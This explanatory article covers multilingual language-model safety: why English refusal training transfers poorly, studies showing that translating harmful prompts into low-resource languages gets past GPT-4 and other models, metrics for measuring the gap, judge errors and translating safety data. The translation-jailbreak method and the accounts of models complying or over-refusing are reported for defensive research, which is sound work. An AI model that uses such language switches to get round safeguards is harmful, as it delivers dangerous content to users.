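# Multilingual safety data and training methods for closing language gaps

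## Why safety training in English leaves gaps in other languages

Multilingual safety training aims to make a language model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones in every language its users write in. Developers have done most safety training in English, and the resulting behaviour carries over to other languages partially and unevenly. A model may refuse a request in English but answer it fully in Bengali or Yoruba.

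Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, mostly from the web, and picks up grammar, facts and a working ability in many languages. A pretrained model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. The second stage, alignment training, turns it into an assistant and includes refusal training. Developers show the model harmful requests with the reply they want, usually a short refusal. They also include harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

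The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), pairs each prompt with one good answer and trains the model to make that answer more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two answers to each prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference to discourage large drift. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to score answers as people would, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. For all of these methods, someone has to supply the prompts and judgements in some language.

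*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) gives a mild example of such a gap. A user asked ChatGPT to play the arrogant son of a rich family and mock the poor. ChatGPT apologised and declined in English, but in Chinese it played the part and said that poor people should work harder. Neither reply does much harm, and the English refusal was arguably the mistake, but ChatGPT responded in opposite ways to the same request.

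Researchers usually measure unsafe behaviour by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers with harmful content. Some papers call it the unsafe rate or the jailbreak success rate (a jailbreak is any way of getting around a model's safety training). The safety gap is the difference in unsafe behaviour between English and another language on requests with the same meaning.

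A model that refuses everything scores well on ASR, so ASR should be reported alongside over-refusal, the share of harmless test prompts that the model refuses. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) tested two small open models on matching prompts in English and 11 other languages. Outside English, Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful requests, while Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones, a problem that ASR alone would miss.

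A high-resource language has a lot of text available for training, and a low-resource language has little. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much pretraining text: above 1% is high-resource, 0.1% to 1% is medium-resource, and below 0.1% is low-resource. The classification doesn't depend on the number of speakers, so Bengali is low-resource despite having some 285 million native speakers. A language with a large web presence can also make up little of a particular model's training text. Chinese made up 0.13% of the pretraining data of LLaMA-2, Meta's 2023 model, according to figures that Wang and colleagues collected.

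### What the 2023 studies found

Three papers documented the problem in October 2023. Each translated a set of harmful prompts and compared a model's replies across languages.

| Study | Prompts per language | Model | Unsafe replies in English | Unsafe replies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | 520 | GPT-4 | 0.96% | 16% to 53% in each of four low-resource languages |
| Deng and colleagues | 315 | ChatGPT | 0.63% | 14.92% on average in three low-resource languages |
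| Deng and colleagues | 315 | GPT-4 | 0.95% | 10.16% on average in three low-resource languages |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,800 | ChatGPT | 1.0% | 15.9% on average in nine other languages |

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) used machine-translated prompts and had people label the replies. Its headline success rate of 79% is higher than any figure in the table because it counts a prompt as a success if the translation into any one of four low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards. The same count over four high-resource languages was about 11%. The 79% figure reasonably reflects what a determined attacker could achieve by trying all four languages, but it is a poor estimate of how often the safeguards fail for an ordinary speaker of one of them.

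Deng and colleagues focus mainly on ordinary speakers, and their test set, MultiJail, has become standard. Native speakers translated its prompts into nine languages. Without a jailbreak instruction, a person who asked in a low-resource language was about three times as likely to get harmful content as one who asked in a high-resource language other than English. When the researchers added a jailbreak instruction to every prompt, failures rose steeply in all languages, and the language's resource level mattered much less.

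Both studies tested the same version of GPT-4 in Bengali, using different prompts, and found attack success rates of 13.27% and 12.7%. But Yong and colleagues class Bengali as mid-resource, while Deng and colleagues class it as low-resource. Averages for "low-resource" languages are therefore comparable between papers only if the papers include the same languages in that group.

Wang and colleagues built a broader test, XSafety, which covers 14 kinds of safety issue in ten widely spoken languages. All four models they tested were less safe in every other supported language than in English. An automatic judge did most of the grading. When people relabelled a sample of ChatGPT's answers, the unsafe share in Hindi fell from 13.6% to 9.3%, compared with 2.3% in English, so the gap was smaller than under automatic grading but still present.

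A low attack success rate did not always mean that the model was safe. When Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4 in Guarani, it gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts, but two-thirds of its replies were neither harmful answers nor refusals. Across the low-resource languages, such replies included nonsense, misreadings of the prompt and replies that only translated the prompt into English.

### The gap in 2026

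The strongest models have largely closed the gap on the simplest test, a harmful request translated with nothing added. An appendix to *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark on national security and public safety, repeats the MultiJail experiment with 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For the leading OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, unsafe rates in low-resource and high-resource languages differed by at most one percentage point. This result probably makes the models look somewhat safer than they are, because MultiJail has been public since 2023 and its prompts may have been in newer models' training data.

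*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) offers similar evidence from different prompts. It compares models' safety scores on English prompts with their scores on the full set of prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53 and Llama 3 8B from 0.61 to 0.53, while two DeepSeek models scored slightly better on the full set. Because the full set includes the English prompts, the drop on the other three languages alone must be about a third larger.

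Small open models are still less safe in other languages than in English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 75 harmful prompts in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave between five and eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, for a total of 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in those five languages. Zero out of 75 is compatible with a true English rate of up to about 4%, which is still well below 9.3%.

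Cheaper commercial models can have the problem too. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the attack success rate (ASR) of GPT-4o Mini rose from 0.18 in English to 0.41 in Yoruba. The ASR of Aya 101, an open multilingual model, was 0.35 lower in Yoruba than in English, but the study attributes this to the model's low comprehension rate in Yoruba (0.28), not to better safety.

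Not every reversal can be explained so simply. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were weakest in English. "Models are less safe outside English" was a fair summary in 2023, but a useful summary now has to specify the model, the language and the kind of prompt.

### How far safety research is about English

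The gap went unmeasured for so long partly because few people looked for it. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a scholarly society for language technology. They selected papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, excluded the 28% that were not about language model safety, and recorded by hand which languages the rest covered.

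English-only papers outnumbered all others in every year, and their lead grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, was studied about a tenth as much as English. Most other languages appeared only in papers that covered many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in one paper that covered about 30 languages, which leaves little room for findings specific to Afrikaans. The gap between English and other languages was largest in work on alignment and jailbreaks. About half of the English-only papers (50.6%) didn't name the language they studied, while every paper on other languages did.

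The same survey looked at top-ranking models on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Of 24 models with a published system report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults). The survey's search for papers was narrow, since it used two keywords and covered one family of venues. But Yong and colleagues chose these venues because they expected more linguistic variety there than at the big machine learning conferences, so the balance between languages is probably worse elsewhere.

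### Three candidate causes

Researchers still disagree about why refusals fail to carry over from English to other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, names uneven pretraining, a shortage of preference data from native speakers, and poor transfer of safety representations among the causes. The model may have seen too little text in a language, had too little safety data in it, or have safety knowledge that it doesn't apply there. More than one of these problems may occur at once, but they need different remedies, so it matters which is the main one in a given model and language.

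Safety training in a low-resource language may have little to build on because the model saw too little pretraining text in that language. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) came to this view in *The Language Barrier* after finding that alignment training helped high-resource languages far more than low-resource ones. A position paper, *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, argues the same from a review of 207 studies. It reports that reward models pick the better of two answers only 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource languages, which is no better than chance. RLHF with such a reward model would not consistently move the language model toward better answers.

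This account does not fully explain the 2023 results. GPT-4 could write coherent, on-topic harmful answers in several low-resource languages. A model with too little ability in a language mostly produces confused answers, as GPT-4 did in Guarani. The dangerous cases seem to be languages in which pretraining has given the model the ability to answer but refusals have not carried over.

That is why Yong and colleagues and Deng and colleagues blamed the safety data in 2023. Pretraining covers many languages, but safety training covers mainly one. Later training experiments fit their explanation. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that English-only alignment did not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), Qwen3-8B still had an attack success rate of 23.39% on MultiJail after safety training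 in high-resource languages alone. The paper concludes that this data contains useful safety knowledge, but that the model cannot reliably apply it to other languages without some training examples in them.

The idea that models have safety knowledge but fail to use it in some languages comes from studying their internal computations. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones, while refusal of harmless requests stayed low. They then examined the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. In high-resource languages, they found a pattern that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The same pattern still separated them in low-resource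 languages, often even when the model went on to answer the harmful prompt. However, the signal was weaker, and harmful prompts less often reached the level associated with refusal. Such a model may need recalibration more than further training on what is harmful.

It is unclear how far this extends to lower-resource languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) extended similar tests to languages such as Bashkir and Tajik. Internal refusal signals extracted from languages in which the model was reasonably safe worked broadly in other languages. Signals from languages in which it was badly unsafe did not reliably change refusals in any language, so the worst-served languages may have little refusal signal of their own to recalibrate.

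### The order of the work

The first step in closing a gap is to measure it on the same prompts in English and the target language, before and after any training. The measurement has to include over-refusal and comprehension as well as attack success rate (ASR), because otherwise a model that misunderstands Yoruba will appear safe.

Translated data, the cheap option, consists of safety prompts or answers that a machine or a person has translated from another language, usually English. Translation leaves artifacts, which are features that native writing would lack, such as lost intent, stiff wording or foreign references. Localized data is translated data that replaces people, groups, places or events with ones from the target culture. Natively written data consists of prompts or answers that speakers write in the target language from the start.

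How much data a team needs, and in which languages, depends on cross-lingual transfer, which is when training in one language changes a model's behaviour in another. The team then has to choose a training method. Besides SFT and DPO, it can train the model on its own English answers or adjust its internal representations directly. It can also use an English pivot, which either translates the request into English or has the model reason in English before it answers.

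Any of these methods can cause over-refusal, reduce general ability or lower language consistency (the share of answers written in the language of the prompt), so the next step is to check for these problems. To catch harmful requests that still get through, a developer can add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The guard model also has to work in the user's language.

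## Measuring the gap before and after training

A team runs a baseline test before training and repeats it unchanged afterwards. The test uses parallel prompts, which are the same requests written in each language, with an identifier linking the versions of each request. Without that link, a difference between the English and Swahili results may come from the prompts rather than the language. The team should also keep every version of a test prompt out of the training data. Otherwise, the model may refuse a Swahili test prompt only because the English version was in its training data.

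A safety test needs harmless counterparts to its harmful prompts to reveal over-refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) scores models on harmful prompts and on "benign twins" of those prompts, and reports results in 59 languages. It also found that English results did not predict results in other languages, so a team has to run the whole test in each language.

The translations also need to be checked. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) combined an automatic quality score with ratings from native speakers, who read 50 prompts per language. Fifty prompts are enough to notice a generally poor translation but not to find rare errors reliably. If 2% of the prompts are badly translated, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them about 36% of the time. Native speakers should therefore also read the prompts with the most surprising results.

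The limit on answer length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), can distort the comparison. An answer that is cut off may never reach its harmful part, and many languages need more tokens than English to express the same thing. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that mixed English, Chinese and Spanish. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, one model's answers were cut off 10% of the time, and the share differed by up to 6.8 percentage points between language mixes. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, only 0.8% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers were cut off.

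The other setting is the number of answers per prompt, since a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers to each prompt and found more variation between runs in low-resource languages than in English. A single run is therefore less reliable in those languages, which matter most here. The number of answers must also stay the same before and after training, because collecting more raises the chance that the model complies at least once.

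### The metrics

Suppose there are $n$ harmful prompts, and let $u_{iL}$ be 1 if the answer to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Then:

$$\text{ASR}_L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_{iL} \qquad\qquad \text{Gap}_L = \text{ASR}_L - \text{ASR}_{\text{English}}$$

Over-refusal is the same kind of average over the harmless prompts, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer.

Parallel prompts make changes easier to detect. Suppose training fixes 20 of 400 prompts in one language and breaks 5 others, so that ASR falls from 25% to 21.25%. If the team compares each prompt with itself, the 95% interval for the improvement is about 1.3 to 6.2 points. If it treats the two runs as unrelated samples, the margin of error is almost 6 points, and the same improvement can't be distinguished from noise.

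**Language consistency** is the share of answers in the language of the prompt. For $m$ prompts in language $L$, with $a_{iL}$ as the answer to prompt $i$:

$$\text{LC}_L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{language}(a_{iL}) = L\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. An ASR for Hindi is weak evidence about Hindi answers if the model mostly replies in English. The two small models that Al Sahili and colleagues tested gave at least 94.6% of their safety answers in the prompt's language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found much lower rates in other small models, which could look up a web page before answering. When the request was not in English, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered in English 54.5% to 71.0% of the time.

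The answer's language can also affect its safety. In the same experiments, four commercial models received an English request and a translated page. The share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% when the models were told to answer in English to 57.4% when they were told to answer in the page's language. Training a model to answer in the user's language could therefore raise its ASR even if it treats the request the same way.

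**Pairwise agreement** is the share of language pairs in which a model behaves the same way on one prompt. With $k$ languages there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so for prompt $i$:

$$\text{PA}_i = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{L<M} \mathbb{1}\left[u_{iL} = u_{iM}\right]$$

The sum counts each pair of languages $L$ and $M$ once, and the overall score is the average over prompts. If a model is unsafe in one of ten languages, its behavior matches in 36 of the 45 pairs, or 80%. If it is unsafe in five, agreement falls to 44%. But a model that gives harmful answers in all ten languages scores 100%, so pairwise agreement means little without the ASR.

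### What a raw attack success rate mixes together

Suppose a model's ASR is 5% in English and 15% in Bengali. The model may be less cautious in Bengali, Bengali may be harder for every model, or a few prompts may have changed meaning in translation. These causes need different remedies, but any of them could produce the same ASRs.

Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to tell a candidate's ability apart from the difficulty of the questions. Here the candidates are language models, the questions are prompts, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability that model $j$ answers prompt $i$ safely in language $L$ is:

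$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

There are four main factors:

- $\theta_j$ is the model's general robustness.
- $\beta_i$ is the hardness of the prompt, which the researchers estimated from English.
- $\gamma_L$ is the difficulty that a language adds for all models.
- $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty of one particular prompt in one particular language.

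The term $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts for a model that is unusually strong or weak in a language, and $\alpha_i$ reflects how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The function $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. In English, $\gamma$, $\tau$ and $\delta$ are zero.

The separation matters because the same drop in safety can call for different responses. Suppose a prompt has $\alpha = 1$ and a model's robustness exceeds the prompt's hardness by 2 in English, so the model answers safely 88% of the time. If the other language reduces that margin by 1.5, the rate drops to 62%. If the 1.5 comes from $\delta$, the model needs training in that language, but if it comes from $\tau$ on a few prompts, a native speaker should read those prompts before any training.

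The study used MultiJail and collected 1.9 million responses in 10 languages. It tested 16 commercial models, each at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Of these, 22 were least safe in English, and they came from 6 of the 16 models. They were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude. Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstanding doesn't explain this difference, since only 2.2% of Grok's replies showed a failure to understand the prompt.

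The researchers repeated the test on XSafety and again found 22 configurations that were weakest in English, out of 53. They take this as evidence that the reversal is not specific to MultiJail. However, the XSafety group had eight fewer Grok configurations and included eight from GPT models that had not shown the reversal before. So the pattern is real, but which models show it depends partly on the prompts.

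Severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme values of $\tau$. Six prompts in MultiJail had lost their meaning. For example, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and drugging a drink had become stealing one. A model that gets such a prompt is answering a different request, so its score for that language partly measures the translator's mistake. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations and found problems in 11% of them: 40 were poor or unintelligible, and another 66 had noticeable problems. Native speakers had also made these translations, so even human translations need checking.

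Bad translations distorted individual prompts, but across the whole set, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. Some correctly translated prompts seemed less threatening in the other culture, or referred to things foreign to it, such as American social security numbers. The English originals also had faults, as an automatic rating classed 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using a stolen card number.

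A team with one model can't fit this equation reliably, because the estimates depend on many models answering the same prompts. But it can still check whether a few prompts fail in Thai for every model it tries. If so, the fault is probably in those prompts.

### Counting only prompts that are safe in English

A simpler way to isolate the effect of language is to drop every prompt that the model already answers unsafely in English. The rate on the remaining prompts is:

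$$\text{Bypass}_L = \frac{\text{prompts safe in English and unsafe in } L}{\text{prompts safe in English}}$$

Suppose a team tests 400 prompts and the model answers 380 of them safely in English. In language X, the model answers 95 of those 380 unsafely. The bypass rate is 95/380, or 25%.

The raw ASR in language X also counts the 20 prompts that were unsafe in English, so it lies between 95/400 (23.75%) if all 20 are safe in X and 115/400 (28.75%) if none are. Subtracting the English ASR of 5% gives a safety gap between 18.75 and 23.75 points. All of these figures are correct, but readers can't compare two reports unless both state which figure they use.

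Some of the 25% may also be due to chance. For example, the 20 English failures could have come from 40 borderline prompts that the model answers unsafely half the time. The other 20 would then be among the 380 prompts it answered safely. A second English run would give unsafe answers to about 10 of those 20, which is a "bypass rate" of 2.6% (10 of 380) without any translation. Repeating the English test takes little effort and shows how much of the rate is unrelated to language.

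Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, measured a rate of this kind for ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. When the English answer was safe, the models' mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Bypasses were concentrated in certain language families, with a broadly similar pattern across models.

These rates are far higher than the differences of at most one point that the leading models showed on MultiJail. The two tests use different models and prompts, though, and MultiJail has only three low-resource languages. Migone also reports that the ordering of languages is confounded with degenerate translation, which produces defective text. The languages that look most dangerous may partly be the ones with the worst translations. Differences between models in how they handle the languages remained after every control for this, so defective text is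 not the whole explanation.

The study also gives a reason not to rank models by such a rate. Migone tried three ways of conditioning that all estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank between them even though their answers were the same. One likely difficulty is that conditioning leaves each model with a different set of prompts. A model that fails on the hardest prompts in English is not scored on them in the other languages, while a safer model is.

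### Answers that are safe by accident

Some harmless replies, like many of GPT-4's in Guarani, come from misunderstanding rather than caution. To account for this, Shen and colleagues in early 2024 measured how often GPT-4's replies were relevant separately from how often they were harmful. Almost 100% of its replies were relevant in high-resource languages, but only about 80% were in low-resource ones.

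Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) call such replies "safe by accident" in *MSTS*. They tested models that accept images as well as text, using prompts whose image and text are dangerous only in combination, such as a photo of bleach with the question of whether to drink it. They classed a reply as safe by design if it recognised the danger, for example by refusing or advising against the act, and as safe by accident if the model misread the prompt, asked for needless clarification, expressed uncertainty or produced nonsense.

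For MiniCPM-2.6, an open model from Tsinghua University, 5.0% of English replies were safe by accident, compared with an average of 47.8% across ten other languages. The table shows results for some of these languages, with 200 prompts in each.

| Language | Unsafe | Safe by accident | Safe by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.0% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| Spanish | 2.5% | 12.5% | 85.0% |
| Chinese | 0.5% | 21.5% | 78.0% |
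| Farsi | 4.0% | 76.5% | 19.5% |
| Arabic | 3.0% | 82.0% | 15.0% |
| Hindi | 36.5% | 56.0% | 7.5% |

The model recognised the danger in 92% of the English cases but only 15% of the Arabic ones. ASR alone would not show this gap, because the unsafe rate is 3.0% in both languages. If we leave out replies that were safe only by accident, the unsafe share is about 3% in English, 17% in Arabic and 83% in Hindi.

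Images probably made the problem worse, since the model also misunderstood fewer English prompts when they were text only. The problem is smaller in stronger models. GPT-4o gave no unsafe replies to these prompts in any language, and 7.0% of its replies were safe by accident, both in English and on average across the other languages. But many teams that train for low-resource languages start from small open models, where the risk is greatest.

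Distinguishing confused replies from refusals is especially important when comparing a model before and after training. If training improves a model's Arabic, some confused replies will become refusals and others harmful answers. The attack success rate (ASR) can then rise even though the model refuses more harmful requests than before. To track these changes, the judge needs at least three labels: unsafe, refused or otherwise handled safely, and not understood.

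A separate comprehension test also helps. Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini to state what each prompt requested without carrying it out, and it recovered the full content of 70.4% of them. They then repeated their main comparison on only those prompts. This is a useful check, but it can't replace the results for all prompts, because the prompts a model understands may differ in other ways from those it doesn't.

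### How far to trust the judge

People can't grade thousands of answers in ten languages on every run, so the judge is usually another language model or a guard model. Its errors can create a false gap. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 5% in both English and language X, and the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers in both. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in English but 8% in X, the measured rates will be about 5% and 12%.

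*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore, in which government AI safety institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The tests covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. A language model graded the answers, people who knew each language graded them again, and the human label counted wherever the two differed.

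The disagreement between human and model judges exceeded 5% in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Human and model judges disagreed |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The model judge did worse in Japanese than in Kiswahili, even though Japanese has far more web text, so a language's resource level is a poor guide to whether a judge can be trusted in it. The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway. The judge often accepted these answers, which makes a model look safer than it is.

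Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English according to the human labels, with every language within roughly 10% to 15% of the English result. Mandarin and Japanese lagged too, so the gap was not limited to low-resource languages. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models answered only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

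An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, so these numbers are not equal to one minus an ASR. They also come from a single run with few annotators per language. A translated prompt can also stop being harmful in a new setting. The Cantonese annotators, who worked in Canada, pointed out that a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* no longer tested copyright violation, because the poem's copyright had expired there.

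Other studies report better agreement, but an average can hide languages where it is lower. Zhang and colleagues had people check 300 of GPT-5.2's grades and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.96 in English and 1.00 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, but between 0.73 and 0.80 in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. Native speakers read the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, while the checkers relied on Google Translate for Arabic, Korean and Swahili. Translation may have removed subtleties that people and the model would have graded differently, which could partly explain the perfect agreement, but 30 answers per language are too few to prove much.

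Judges agree more readily on whether an answer is a refusal than on whether it is unsafe. In a pilot by Zhou and colleagues, replacing one judge with another raised the unsafe rate for the same Gemini answers from 6.4% to 17.4%, but the difference between the two kinds of prompt fell only from 11.5 to 9.9 points. A team can therefore trust a change measured with one fixed judge more than the absolute rate, provided the judge's errors don't change with the style of the answers. Training can change that style, for instance by adding warnings, so human raters should grade a sample of answers in each language before and after training.

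It also helps to give the judge the original English prompt, as Al Sahili and colleagues did, so that it doesn't have to interpret a translated request. However, this makes a mistranslated prompt harder to notice. Another check is to translate the answers into English and grade them again. *Who Pays More for Safety?* did this when measuring the downsides of safety training. The average result barely changed, but the two sets of grades for individual answers correlated at only about 0.8.

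### Wrong readings and how each one shows

| Wrong reading | What may have happened | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A low ASR means the model is safe in this language. | The model didn't understand the prompts. | Many replies neither refuse nor comply, and the model can't restate the request. |
| ASR fell, so training worked. | The model now refuses almost everything. | Refusals of the harmless twins rose as well. |
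| ASR rose, so training made the model less safe. | The model understands the language better. | Confused replies fell, while refusals and unsafe answers both rose. |
| The gap narrowed, so the other language improved. | English got worse. | The English ASR rose and the other language's stayed level. |
| The model is weak in this language. | A few prompts changed meaning in translation. | The same prompts fail for several unrelated models. |
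| The whole bypass rate is due to translation. | Some prompts are borderline in every language. | A second English run also gives unsafe answers to prompts that were safe in the first. |
| High pairwise agreement means the model is safe everywhere. | The model is equally unsafe everywhere. | The ASR is high in English too. |
| One model is safer than another. | The method of scoring decided the order. | The order changes with a different judge or a different way of conditioning. |
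| The judge is reliable because it agrees with people overall. | It is reliable in English and weak elsewhere. | Human grading in each language finds more errors in some than in others. |

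## Making safety data by translating English data

When the baseline test shows a gap, a team needs training examples in the target language, and the cheapest way to get them is to translate English safety data. The team chooses English prompts, translates them, translates or rewrites the answers, filters the results automatically, and asks speakers of the language to review them. Translation errors do more harm in training data than in test prompts, where each one spoils a single measurement, because the model learns the wrong behavior from them.

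### Choosing the English prompts

Public English prompt sets are free and already labelled, but many multilingual test sets are translations of them, so a team has to check for overlap. A language model can write new prompts cheaply. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used Grok 3 to write scenarios set in particular African countries, partly because other models' safety mechanisms blocked sensitive topics. Prompts written by people cost the most. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from English queries from a Google-led project in which 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries wrote prompts about local problems.

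The selection has to include harmless prompts in every language, or the model can learn to refuse prompts just because they are in Swahili, for example. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open guard model for 46 languages, addresses this by including both harmful and harmless examples in every language. It also pairs each harmful topic with a harmless one that uses much the same vocabulary, such as a request to write malware and a question about detecting it.

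They kept each prompt, its twin and all its translations in the same part of the data (training, validation or test), because a search for duplicate text won't match a Swahili prompt to its English original.

### Translating the prompts

A dedicated translation system such as Google Translate is cheap and rarely refuses, but users can't tell it what to preserve. A general language model can follow such instructions but may refuse to translate. Human translators are the most expensive option and still make mistakes, as the faults in MultiJail show.

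Al Sahili and colleagues used a stronger model to choose a translator, a method they call reasoning-guided translation. They were making test sets in 11 languages, but the method would work for training data too. GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote three sets of translation instructions, and five cheaper models tried each set on 70 Thai items. The researchers chose GPT-5-mini with instructions not to make prompts safer or more harmful. It produced 68 well-formed translations out of 70, at a projected $97 for about 23,000 translations. All 70 of GPT-5.1's translations were well-formed, but it would have cost $145. The cheapest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, would have cost $5, but only 59 of its translations were well-formed with the same instructions.

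These counts measure only whether the output had the right fields, kept all the numbers and contained no refusal. They also come from a single language, so they are weak evidence of which model translates best into Bengali.

### Why translators refuse, and what goes missing

A request to translate a harmful prompt contains the text that safety training teaches a model to refuse. Some services add a separate content filter, which can block even ordinary sentences. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 sentences (0.55%) in a standard translation test. GPT-3.5 translated one sentence, about an apartment that exploded when an official arrived, into Polish, but the request to translate it into Czech triggered the filter.

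Failures are much more common with safety data. In the two sets for which Al Sahili and colleagues kept a repair log, 978 of 6,820 translations (14%) failed at first. Some were refusals, and others had broken formatting or missing messages. A first round of repairs with GPT-4o recovered 392, and further rounds left four missing (99.94% coverage). Each repair started from the English text so that gaps in a failed translation wouldn't carry over.

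A team that drops failed translations probably loses its most clearly harmful prompts, because those are the most likely to trigger a refusal. The remaining data is then milder than the English original, and each language may lose different prompts.

There are several ways to get around models' refusals to translate. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on translation examples made it refuse less often. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test set for seven African languages, used Google Translate for every language except Yoruba, because Google Translate didn't reliably keep Yoruba's accent marks. For Yoruba, it used an open model adapted to African languages, because commercial language models refused too often.

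*Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (Paul, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) used a guard model to pick out the unsafe examples, about 5% of the data. Google Translate translated those into Hindi, and Llama-3.1-405B translated the rest. This avoids most refusals to translate, but the unsafe examples are in Google's Hindi and the harmless ones mostly in Llama's. A model trained on them could learn to refuse Hindi that sounds like Google Translate. Nobody seems to have tested for this, but it is easy to avoid by also using Google to translate the harmless counterparts of the unsafe examples.

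Models that check the data can refuse too. Azime and colleagues asked three models to judge answers to their prompts and counted the judgements that failed or that the provider blocked:

| Judge | Unsafe prompts in English | Unsafe prompts in African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A trial in English would have made Gemini look usable.

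### Translating or rewriting the answers

Translating the English answer is cheap and usually preserves the decision to refuse or help. Azime and colleagues had Grok 3 write a reasoned refusal for each unsafe prompt and a helpful answer for each safe one, then translated both with Google Translate. Such answers need to be checked for factual accuracy as well as language. For example, one of their refusals cites a Congolese law by number, and a fluent Swahili speaker can't tell from the text whether the law exists. HaloGuard's harmless prompts draw on real statutes and court cases, and its developers searched for each one and found errors in about 3% of the citations.

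A team can instead translate only the prompt and have a model write a new answer in the target language. The answer may sound more natural than a translated one, and it responds to the prompt as translated. But a model that is unsafe in the language may comply with the harmful request, and one that is weak in the language may write a poor refusal. The team therefore needs a stronger model for this step, which may not exist for the smallest languages.

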